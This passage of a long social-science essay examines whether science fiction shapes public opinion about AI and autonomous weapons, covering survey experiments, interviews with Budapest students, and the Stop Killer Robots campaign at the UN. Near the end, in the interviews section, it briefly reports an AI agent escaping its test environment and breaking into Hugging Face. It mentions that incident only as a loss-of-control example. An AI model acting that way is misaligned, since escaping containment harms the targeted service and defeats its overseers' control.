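Surveys do not show whether science fiction changed its viewers or attracted people who already thought that way. Researchers can settle this for a single film, picture or phrase by randomly choosing who sees it. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the 400 who are keen on technology mostly become viewers if left to choose. If a researcher instead tosses a coin for each person, about 200 of the keen people land in each group, along with about half of the anxious people, the engineers and the *Star Trek* fans, so the researcher does not need to know in advance which traits matter. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be what they saw.

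Randomly assigning a few dozen students to watch a film or not can show that the film changed those students. But unless the participants are also randomly sampled from the public, the experiment gives little idea of how the film would affect people unlike them, such as retired lorry drivers. Researchers can also assign only what fits into a session, such as a question, an article or one full-length film, so these experiments can't measure the effect of a childhood spent watching *The Terminator*.

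### A frightening name

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, accused it of scaring the public with its name. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this with a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She asked how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines, using dry military wording for half of them and "lethal robots" for the other half. She then asked about a ban campaign, giving one half its real name and calling it a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons for the other.

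A majority opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% of the sample who opposed them strongly. The wording made almost no difference to the answers to either question. With 500 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error for comparing the halves is about six percentage points, so Carpenter's result is evidence against a large effect, but she could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

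Opposite effects could also have cancelled each other out. A reader of the blog suggested that the phrase "killer robots" sounds like something from a comic book and makes the issue harder to take seriously. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities.

Carpenter concluded that the campaigners were drawing on public concern rather than creating it. The result fits that view, but it cannot show where the concern came from. Both halves of the sample read about machines that choose human targets, which is alarming whatever the machines are called. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?* (Carpenter, 2013) also reported that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. Soldiers watch films too, but they have other grounds for their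 opinions about weapons.

### A reminder of films

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later ran a fuller experiment, which they described on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, and half saw it afterwards. The list measured everyone's viewing and also primed those who saw it first. Young and Carpenter also retested the "killer robots" label.

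Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on opinion across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons, but only the most devoted fans opposed them more strongly if they had seen the list first.

Fans' greater opposition is a correlation that self-selection could explain. Their extra opposition after a reminder is better evidence of an effect because the order of the questions was random. It suggests that fans connect the films with real weapons in a way that other people do not.

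Even this result has a weakness, because half of the sample reported their viewing only after answering questions about armed machines, which may have reminded them of films like *RoboCop*. The people classed as heavy viewers may therefore have differed slightly between the two halves.

A reminder can strongly affect fans without visibly affecting the public as a whole. Suppose one American in ten is a devoted fan, and a reminder turns 15 in every 100 fans against the weapons. That raises national opposition by only 1.5 points, far too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect. The survey would also have only about 50 fans in each half, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 50 is about 20 points. If fans are that rare, any finding about them needs to be repeated with a much larger sample.

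Young and Carpenter inferred that public opposition came mainly from reasonable fears about the weapons, not from films or activists' language. They may be right, but the reminder could also have failed because respondents were already thinking of the Terminator. Most Americans have known about the film for decades, and a question about machines that decide whom to kill probably brings it to mind without a reminder.

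### What counts as a neutral question

Carpenter's 2013 survey led Horowitz, another political scientist, to run an experiment testing how firm the opposition was. He defends the experiment in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Some participants considered autonomous weapons without further context. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were, or were not, more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary.

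Horowitz concluded that public opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended "the public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war for matters that no specific rule covers. Human Rights Watch had used the clause to argue for a ban, and Carpenter had run her survey partly to see whether the public was as appalled as the organisation said.

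In a reply on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that people who have just read that a weapon works and saves soldiers' lives will naturally be more supportive of it. She thought researchers who want to know what the public thinks should use the plainest possible words, offer no arguments and let people explain their answers. She had done this in 2013, and Good Authority published her analysis of the explanations. Most arguments for the weapons were about saving American lives, and few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for fearing the weapons.

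She also thought the experiment was one-sided. Her own respondents had worried about weapons that malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely, but Horowitz had not told anyone to imagine those outcomes. She argued that conscience is about what people think is right, even when something else would be more useful.

Horowitz answered that he had measured how easily opinion moves, not the public conscience. If people had still rejected the weapons after hearing the case for them, he would have had strong evidence of firm opposition. He also doubted that Carpenter's questions were neutral, because asking about "autonomous weapons" mixes attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons. A pacifist, for example, will oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons. Open questions also have a drawback, since people often find it hard to put moral feelings into words.

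Carpenter is right that answers from people who have just heard one side do not measure public opinion. Horowitz's comparison between groups is still valid, because the groups answered the same question and differed only in what they had read beforehand. His sample was not nationally representative, which makes the percentages less reliable but matters less for the comparison.

Horowitz did not test contexts in which a weapon malfunctions or turns on its owners. These matter more for the influence of films than the contexts he tested, because they are the standard plot of the killer-robot frame. He strongly suspected that describing the weapons as worse than the alternatives would increase opposition. That is plausible, but his experiment showed only that people become more favourable to the weapons after reading something favourable about them.

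### Menacing pictures

At least one study has directly tested the complaint that newspapers frightened readers with pictures of the Terminator. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults whose answers about science fiction Brewer and colleagues later analysed. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Respondents were also randomly assigned to read a sentence based on the social progress frame, a sentence based on the Pandora's box frame, both or neither. The Pandora's box sentence warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

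Participants also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none. One set showed Amazon's voice-controlled Echo speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri. Another showed two friendly-looking household robots. The third, menacing set showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron. Combining the four text conditions with the four picture conditions produced 16 groups of about 120 people each. Everyone then answered the questions in Brewer and colleagues' scale of support for AI, which runs from 0 to 4.

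| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only significant difference was between people who had read just the hopeful sentence and people who had read just the alarming one. It was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.17). If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

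The pictures had no significant effect on support for AI by themselves, but they did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the alarming sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the Echo and Siri with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture of Ultron has no obvious message without accompanying text.

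The 0.48-point gap is between the two most extreme of the 16 groups. With groups of this size, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither text nor pictures had any effect. But chance would be unlikely to put the two best-matched combinations at opposite ends, and the test for combined effects was significant. A Terminator picture may therefore make a frightening article a little more frightening, but there is no sign that it weakens the effect of a cheerful one.

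Obozintsev also ran an experiment with a longer text, a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. She edited it into four versions, and 176 students each read one. The hopeful version described how the software might help doctors and nutritionists. The worrying version described insurers and employers monitoring people's moods. A third version included both sets of claims, and the fourth included neither.

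Obozintsev found one significant result across 12 measures of emotion and opinion. Students who had read both sides felt more hope and enthusiasm than we would expect from the separate effects of each side. This combined effect accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. But she ran three tests on each measure, 36 in all, and at the usual threshold one or two should be significant by chance. She also did not check that the students had read the article.

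When asked an open question about what came to mind when they heard about AI, most students mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Some wrote "Robot apocalypse" or "Skynet / The Terminator movies", although the article was about software that reads faces. One short article had evidently not displaced the ideas they already had, and a new warning may have added little to them.

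### A whole film

Reading a sentence or seeing a picture is a poor substitute for watching a whole film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues report an experiment that used complete films. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him, and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who investigate a man with a time machine. Both films are near-future science fiction of similar length, and the students found them equally absorbing, but only the first has a robot. The students answered questions right after the film and again about 16 days later.

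This experiment does not show that a friendly film made people more willing to use robots. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who had watched *Robot and Frank* were 0.16 points more willing to use a care robot immediately afterwards and 0.12 points more willing two weeks later, but neither difference was close to significant (p = .54 and p = .65). With so few students, the true immediate effect could be anywhere from a decrease of a third of a point to an increase of two-thirds of a point.

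The film did give the students a much clearer idea of what such a robot might do. Their clarity scores were a full point higher than the control group's, and still 0.97 points higher at the second test. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a film can have a lasting effect. The effect is modest, though, because one measure of clarity was whether students could name chores that a robot might do for an old person, and they had just watched a robot doing them.

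Appel and colleagues also found that the film had an indirect effect on willingness. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with a rise of 0.38 points in how well care robots fitted a student's self-image, and each extra point of fit went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points, which is significantly above zero.

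Only the film was randomly assigned, however. A student who already liked the thought of a robot carer might for that reason have both understood the robot better and been more willing to use one. The indirect effect is also larger than the total effect of 0.16, so other effects of the film must have worked in the opposite direction, by about 0.17 points. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clear idea of a care robot may put some people off.

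*Robot and Frank* is a gentle comedy in which the robot is a good companion, so the experiment cannot show how *Ex Machina* would have affected viewers. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous human hubris might produce a more negative reaction.

Dark stories seem able to change some attitudes in one sitting. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) describes three experiments on dystopian fiction, though not on AI. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but the experiments found no sign of the loss of trust in politics that critics usually expect. A film about killer robots might similarly leave people no more afraid of AI but more willing to approve of sabotaging a laboratory, and a survey about fear would not detect that change.

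### Longer warnings

More recent experiments have mostly used text, and longer texts have had larger effects than Bingaman and colleagues' single sentences. In May 2024, researchers had about 1,700 Americans read a mock news article, just over 400 words long, about either the benefits or the risks of AI, while another 1,330 read only a definition. On a scale from 1 to 7, the benefits article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points. The risks article lowered them by 0.80 points and slightly increased support for federal regulation.

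The articles covered so many subjects that nobody can tell which passages caused the effect. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. Impatient people therefore stayed in the control group but were removed from the others, so the comparison was no longer perfectly random. That probably does not explain an effect as large as 0.80 points, but it makes the exact figure doubtful.

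In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of wording and content. In early 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems. Half of the versions gave the software human traits, for example by describing how it "thinks", and the other half did not. The wording made little or no difference to opinions, much as "killer robots" had made little difference in Carpenter's survey.

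Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, and their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view had changed than if it hadn't. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after reading, an hour or less apart, but did not compare them with those of people who had read something else. Some readers may therefore have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after reading. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because everyone answered the same question both times.

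Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a different worry, that talk of extinction makes people forget about present problems. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. People who read warnings about extinction became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this leaves open whether the warnings affect what governments focus on or fund.

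Concern may not lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships are more effective subjects. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of them work for advocacy groups, which have a practical interest in finding messages that succeed.

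These experiments suggest that a direct argument is more powerful than a label or a picture. They are weaker evidence about fiction, because readers of a warning know that somebody wants them to believe it, while people watching a film are not usually being asked to believe anything.

### One film and fifty

An effect too small to find in an experiment could still matter over a lifetime. Suppose one film about a murderous machine lowers support for AI by 0.02 points on Bingaman and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. A researcher would need about 32,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Yet fifty such films would lower support by a whole point if the effects added up and never faded. Nobody has shown that they add up, and viewers may well learn nothing new from the fiftieth film.

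The opposite mistake is to treat a large immediate effect as a lasting one. Bingaman, Obozintsev and Hou and their colleagues all measured opinions in the same session in which people saw the text or pictures. A reader who feels gloomier about AI right after reading a doomsday text may feel normal again within days. When Appel and colleagues followed up with their students, the lasting effect was on knowledge about robots.

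In a better test of cultivation, researchers would pay volunteers to watch a series every week for a year. A random half would watch series about dangerous machines, and the other half would watch detective stories, for example. Researchers would question both groups before, during and a year after the viewing. The ideal volunteers would be teenagers who had not yet seen many stories about dangerous machines, since most adults have. Some would drop out, and others in either group would watch films like *The Terminator* outside the study. Even without these problems, the experiment would measure the effect of only one year of viewing, while the people who first encountered ChatGPT in 2022 had often been watching such stories for thirty years.

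## Interviews before and after ChatGPT

Researchers cannot reproduce a childhood of science fiction in an experiment, but they can interview people who had one. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old and attended several universities. To interview laypeople, Vicsek and Pinter excluded anyone who studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or who worked in IT. They did not seek out film fans, and only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction.

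The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen. Few surveys separate what people can imagine from what they expect. A person who can describe a war against robots in detail may be quite sure that it will never happen, and a question about what first comes to mind would not reveal this.

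### Films in the students' answers

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Hardly anyone did when Cave and colleagues asked British adults to describe AI, but much of this difference probably comes from the method. The students talked for 30 to 60 minutes and were asked to describe a very negative future involving robots, which easily brings film plots to mind.

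Only eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by the genre may still draw on it. That is a fair reading, but a mention is weak evidence of influence, since 43 of the other 52 students (83%) mentioned science fiction, about the same proportion as in the group of eight. People also bring up films to disagree with them. One student said that films show people forming emotional bonds with robots, but that she could not imagine this happening to her.

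Some students knew the plots without having seen the films. One who never watched science fiction had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and online jokes. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

### The imagination gap

The students described bad futures as stories in which people fled burning cities, machines ruled as dictators, or humans had nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that "healthcare and education would be much better", and another hoped that robots would cook and wash the dishes. More than half of the 60 students said the bad future was easier to talk about.

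Vicsek and Pinter call this imbalance the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. Films had given the students characters and turning points for imagining a disaster, but hardly any for imagining a future they might want. The students' few positive examples were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, though in *Elysium* the rich have left a ruined Earth for a comfortable space station. Some students drew only on a film's pleasant opening scenes, before anything goes wrong.

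The good futures students imagined were also close to the present. They extended technology the students already knew, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled homes, while the disasters they imagined changed all of society.

The gap is believable, although Vicsek and Pinter give no figures for how long or detailed the two kinds of answer were. Their explanation is less certain, because contentment may be hard to describe in any field, whether or not films have covered it. One student remarked that a world where everyone is satisfied offers little drama. Interviewers could test the explanation by asking the same students to describe the best and worst futures of something that films rarely cover, such as farming.

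Hughes and Kitzinger's British focus groups offer a partial answer. Participants could hardly name a story about GM crops, but they easily described what might go wrong. One participant, whose group had mentioned *The Day of the Triffids*, a story about killer plants, thought the real danger was that a crop would work only with one company's chemicals, and that such companies were growing larger than most countries. So people can picture a bad future in detail without a film if the news gives them enough information.

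Comments from the same groups support the idea that hopeful stories matter. Discussing nanotechnology, one participant recalled the tiny robots that heal an android in *Star Trek*. Several noted that mobile phones had appeared in the series before they became real. Participants often took these hopeful images more seriously than the frightening ones. The technologies, the country and the decade were different, but it is reasonable to think that the Budapest students would have described better futures more fully if they had known more stories about them.

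### Material for conversation

Vicsek and Pinter take their view of media influence from *Talking Politics* (1992), by the American sociologist William Gamson. He studied conversations among working people in the Boston area about affirmative action, nuclear power, troubled industries and the Arab-Israeli conflict. He thought that media influence what people think without determining it, by supplying phrases, examples and facts that people combine with what they know from their own lives and use for their own purposes.

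In a later chapter in *Social Movements*, Gamson compares a complicated issue to a forest where media frames provide maps and signposts, but many people make their own paths. The roughly forty groups he studied drew on much more than the news, including advertising slogans and films.

Unlike personal experience, material from the media is familiar to other people too. When an interviewer in Budapest asked about a distant negative future, one student said, "Like the Matrix!" and could expect the interviewer to understand what she meant. About a third of the students used a film in this way. Hughes and Kitzinger had found the same habit in Britain, where people used "Frankenstein" as shorthand for the dangers of creating life artificially or for scientists who go too far.

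Film references are a convenient shorthand for speakers, but they are hard for researchers to interpret. A person who says "like *The Matrix*" may be thinking of machines that rule over people, of life inside a simulation, or just of something very bad. Unless the interviewer asks a further question, the researcher can't tell whether the person means killer robots or loss of control.

Gamson also noticed that, in conversation, people rarely framed an issue in ways that activists used but the mass media ignored. The imagination gap is the similar claim that people seldom describe hopeful futures because they have seldom come across them.

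But people who draw on a film's plot don't always accept its message. Two of Hughes and Kitzinger's participants had seen *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a scientist tries to produce another Hitler by cloning. They found it reassuring because they thought it showed that upbringing matters and that a clone need not turn out evil. In Budapest, a few students found films about AI so relentlessly negative that they reacted by becoming more favourable to the technology.

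### Film clips in Texas

Nader and colleagues introduced the films themselves in their focus groups at the University of Texas. They recruited film students, computer science students and university staff, and began with general questions about AI. They then showed clips from *Terminator 2*, described Skynet, and asked whether worrying about that kind of apocalypse was justified. Later they showed material from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Her*, along with pictures of friendlier robots such as WALL-E and R2-D2.

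Participants voiced fears about bias, privacy and surveillance more often than fears of doomsday, even though the researchers had shown them clips featuring Skynet. This is some evidence against the idea that films determine what people worry about, since the clips should have steered the conversation towards doomsday. One participant said that AI would not cause a doomsday but that "someone would cause a doomsday scenario with AI". No participant believed that a person could have an emotional connection with an AI like the one in *Her*, a view that looks dated now that people form attachments to chatbots.

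The participants were not typical members of the public. Some were studying filmmaking and others computer science, and the computer science students may not have wanted to sound frightened of the Terminator in front of others. Nader and colleagues do not report the number of groups or participants. They used the discussions mainly to write questions for their national survey.

The Texas and Budapest results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants were discussing different things. Students in Budapest brought up films when interviewers asked for the worst future they could imagine. The Texas participants were discussing what harm AI might really do, and they drew on problems they knew from the news or from using technology. The Budapest students also became more cautious about films when the conversation moved from what they could imagine to what they expected.

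### After ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, many of the Budapest students had never used an advanced AI system. Several said they knew only assistants such as Siri, which they did not consider real AI. Their ideas about the future often came mainly from films. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and based their expectations on these programs. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether AI would make fair decisions.

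In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that machines would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. In 2024 and 2025, hardly anyone assumed this, and some worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

This fits Gamson's observation that people tend to trust what they have experienced over what they know secondhand. But students drew different lessons from the experience: some found the old films more believable because chatbots already talked fluently, while others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the films were. Using AI also gave students more material for imagining good futures, but it did not close the imagination gap. Those futures still looked much like the present, and many students still struggled to describe them.

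Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different people in each round, so they cannot show that any individual student's views changed. They also do not report separate counts for each round. The 50 students who mentioned science fiction could have been 28 before ChatGPT and 22 after it, or 25 each time. Even if both groups had been random samples, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 30 can be as large as 25 percentage points, so Vicsek and Pinter could easily have missed a moderate decline.

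The students' explanations are better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the interview dates. Several in the second round said that their views had shifted over time, and many referred to programs they had used. But people don't always remember what they used to think. The students had also lived through two years of news about AI, including the expert warnings of 2023 that coincided with a jump in Americans' concern. They could have learned to worry about misinformation or lost jobs from the news without using ChatGPT. To separate these influences, researchers would have needed to interview the same students twice and ask about their news habits as well as their use of AI.

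Sixty long interviews are enough to identify common ways of reasoning, especially when the same ones turn up in both rounds. But they cannot show what proportion of Hungarians reason this way, let alone how retired people or factory workers reason. Vicsek and Pinter point out that young and educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, but have probably seen more dystopian stories. This makes it hard to guess whether a broader sample would have talked about films more or less.

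### When a danger sounds like a film

Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Students usually thought films exaggerate problems that could be real. As one put it, "they all have a little bit of truth in them". But they typically placed disasters like those in films 100 to 200 years away.

Vicsek and Pinter think this distance makes the dangers seem less urgent. They add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. This second point is an inference, because their interviewers did not present students with a documented risk and test whether its resemblance to a film made them take it less seriously. The students may also have given distant dates partly because the interviews asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which encouraged them to think in centuries.

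Hughes and Kitzinger recorded conversations that come closer to showing such a dismissal. Some of their participants found it laughable that Prince Charles had taken up the idea of "grey goo", in which tiny robots overrun the world. One woman giggled at a novel in which such robots struggle to get into a car when they could have gone through the keyhole. That hole in the plot doesn't show whether tiny machines could be dangerous. Similarly, a person may rightly find time-travelling assassins absurd but wrongly conclude that no AI system will ever resist being switched off. Resemblance to a film is not evidence that a danger is real either, and the participants may well have been right to laugh at grey goo.

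The only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology was made up of Muslim women. They too began with science fiction, recalling machines that could identify people on sight. They linked these machines to the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that governments would use the technology to watch them. Gamson argues that a frame is stronger when it draws on both media and personal experience, which would explain why these women did not treat the machines as a joke.

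When Vicsek and Pinter finished their interviews in February 2025, hardly anyone had experienced losing control of an AI system. Vicsek and Pinter treat machine uprisings as a remote danger that may distract people from nearer ones, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. The journal accepted their article on 1 July 2026, the same month that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. The break-in makes loss of control harder to treat as a distant danger, although it was not an uprising. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also offer little evidence of distraction, since people who read about extinction remained just as concerned about present harms.

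An experiment could test whether comparisons to *The Terminator* make people dismiss AI incidents. Researchers could describe the Hugging Face break-in to two randomly chosen groups, compare it to the film for only one of them, and ask both how serious it was. The nearest existing evidence is Carpenter's survey, in which the name "killer robots" barely changed people's answers, but that survey was about armed machines. A software agent that escapes its test environment is less obviously alarming, so a joke about Skynet might do more to make people dismiss it.

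## How fiction and media frames entered policy debates

Examples of politicians and campaigners mentioning films about AI are easy to find, but a mention proves little by itself. A minister who brings up the Terminator may be explaining his own worry or mocking someone else's.

### Four roles for a film

A film, or the frame it made familiar, can draw attention to a subject, supply words for discussing it, change a decision or help discredit an opponent. Demonstrating each of these effects requires different evidence.

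| Role | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing attention | Coverage or official meetings increase after the film, and no other event explains it | The film has many views |
| Supplying words | Speeches, headlines or laws use terms from the film | The terms were already common before the film |
| Changing a decision | Drafts, minutes or testimony show that officials had planned something else | An official says he watched the film |
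| Discrediting an opponent | Someone compares an argument to the film, and others then reject the argument for that reason | Someone makes the comparison |

Showing that a film supplied words to a policy debate is fairly easy, because speeches and headlines are on record. Showing that it changed a decision is much harder, since officials seldom write down what they would have done otherwise. A name that puts a campaign in the headlines may also weaken its influence on decisions by letting opponents call it childish.

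### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

In November 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The following April, it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments held their first expert meeting on the subject in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs.

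Charli Carpenter, whose surveys tested the campaign's name, also studied the campaigners. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates and attended key campaign events, because scholars who linked popular culture to world politics had rarely used such observations. She built on what political scientists call constitutive theories, which hold that films help create the shared ideas people use in arguments, rather than causing a person to act differently. For example, "killer robots" means something to a diplomat before anyone has explained it. A constitutive claim can be true without predicting who wins the argument, because both sides can use the same ideas.

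The articles Carpenter cites show campaigners, journalists and critics all using these ideas. In February 2014, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, published a post on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The remake of *RoboCop* had just come out, and its plot is unusually close to the campaign's subject. A company sells armed robots abroad but cannot use them in the United States, where the law forbids machines to make life-and-death decisions, so it puts a wounded policeman inside one. In May, a week before the first UN meeting, Wareham published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

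Journalists readily used film references. On the day the meeting opened, a Wall Street Journal blog ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", borrowing the subtitle of *Terminator 2*. An Economist blog had asked "Terminator or Robocop?" the year before.

At other times, campaigners left fiction out. Human Rights Watch again made its case in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, also used "autonomous weapons" in the headline of its November 2026 count of supportive states. Reporters covering the same conference preferred the older phrase, as in Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026). These few headlines are not a representative sample, and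 journalists can hardly avoid a phrase that is part of the campaign's name. Still, campaigners clearly no longer need to promote the phrase for it to stay in use.

Critics accused the campaigners of scaremongering from the start. Forbes published Gregory McNeal's "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme" in February 2013, two months before the campaign launched. Later, an essay on New Paradigms Forum, the website of former American arms-control official Christopher Ford, blamed activists for hindering policy debates with "endless Terminator tropes".

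This accusation is partly right, since campaigners surely chose the name "killer robots" to attract attention. But it also implies that people oppose the weapons because the name scares them, and in Carpenter's surveys the name barely changed people's answers. The critics' articles show that the campaign's opponents tried to discredit it by associating it with films, but not that any government turned against a treaty for that reason.

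Erin Connolly of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, argued in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI* that the image of threatening robots, combined with unclear government policy, had damaged the Pentagon's ability to work with technology companies. She mentioned cancelled projects and ethical concerns but did not show that films had caused them. In the best-known case of the time, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees' letter began with the belief that Google "should not be in the business of war", an objection that does not depend on a fear of robots.

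### Slaughterbots

In 2017 supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons made their own film, *Slaughterbots*, which lasts about eight minutes. It begins with a businessman on a stage presenting a drone that fits in his hand. The drone recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that the AI researcher Stuart Russell presented the film in Geneva during the UN talks, at an event hosted by the campaign. Russell also appears at the end of the film to warn that the technology already exists.

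Russell told Gizmodo that he took part in the film because government ministers and military lawyers were "stuck in the 1950s", arguing over whether a machine can ever be truly autonomous. That argument doesn't arise in the film, because its drones have no minds or desire to rule, and people choose the victims. The film therefore fits the killer-robot frame but does not depict a loss of control.

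Some of the diplomats were responding to a different story, in which robots take over. Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador and the chair of the talks, said that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge, Digital Trends reported. Whether or not he had *Slaughterbots* in mind, his reassurance does not address the film, in which humans remain in charge throughout and are the source of the danger.

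There is stronger evidence that *Slaughterbots* drew attention to its subject than there is for most films. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's own research centre, mentions coverage in major newspapers and discussion at think tanks. The Future of Life Institute, which produced the film with Russell, reported more than 70 million views in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). Both organisations had reason to stress the film's success. UN talks on autonomous weapons, held the week the film was released, would also have received some coverage without it, but several articles were about the film itself.

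Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, was among the people the short film *Slaughterbots* drew into a debate. He objected that its scenario depends on governments mass-producing such drones and failing to keep them from terrorists, while nobody finds a workable defence. Russell and several colleagues replied in print, and Scharre ended the exchange with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, where he observed that people can look at the same technology and disagree about its future. The film was useful because it led both sides to state which steps of the story they believed.

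There is no comparable sign that the film changed a decision. The institute released the sequel just before the convention's December 2021 review conference, which ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The next review conference, five years later, also ended without one.

### The UN talks in November 2026

The 128 states in the convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block a negotiation that all the others want. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked one on 21 November. The campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

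The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Its Swiss president defended the decision as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The recorded reasons for the opposition are legal and military. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. European diplomats also named Britain,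 South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules. A government that is buying these weapons, or expects to face them, has an obvious reason to resist a ban, regardless of how its diplomats view the campaign's name.

Fiction can also serve opponents of a ban. In written contributions to the talks between 2014 and 2022, the United States presented autonomous weapons as a way to protect people, carry out commanders' decisions and use force more accurately than humans can. Scholars of international relations have compared this with the hopeful side of the first two *Terminator* films, in which a machine can also be a guardian. The likeness is real, but it is poor evidence that the United States borrowed from the films, since armies were praising guided missiles for their accuracy long before *Terminator 2* and a government lawyer could have written the same sentences without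 having seen it.

### The House of Lords and distorted stories

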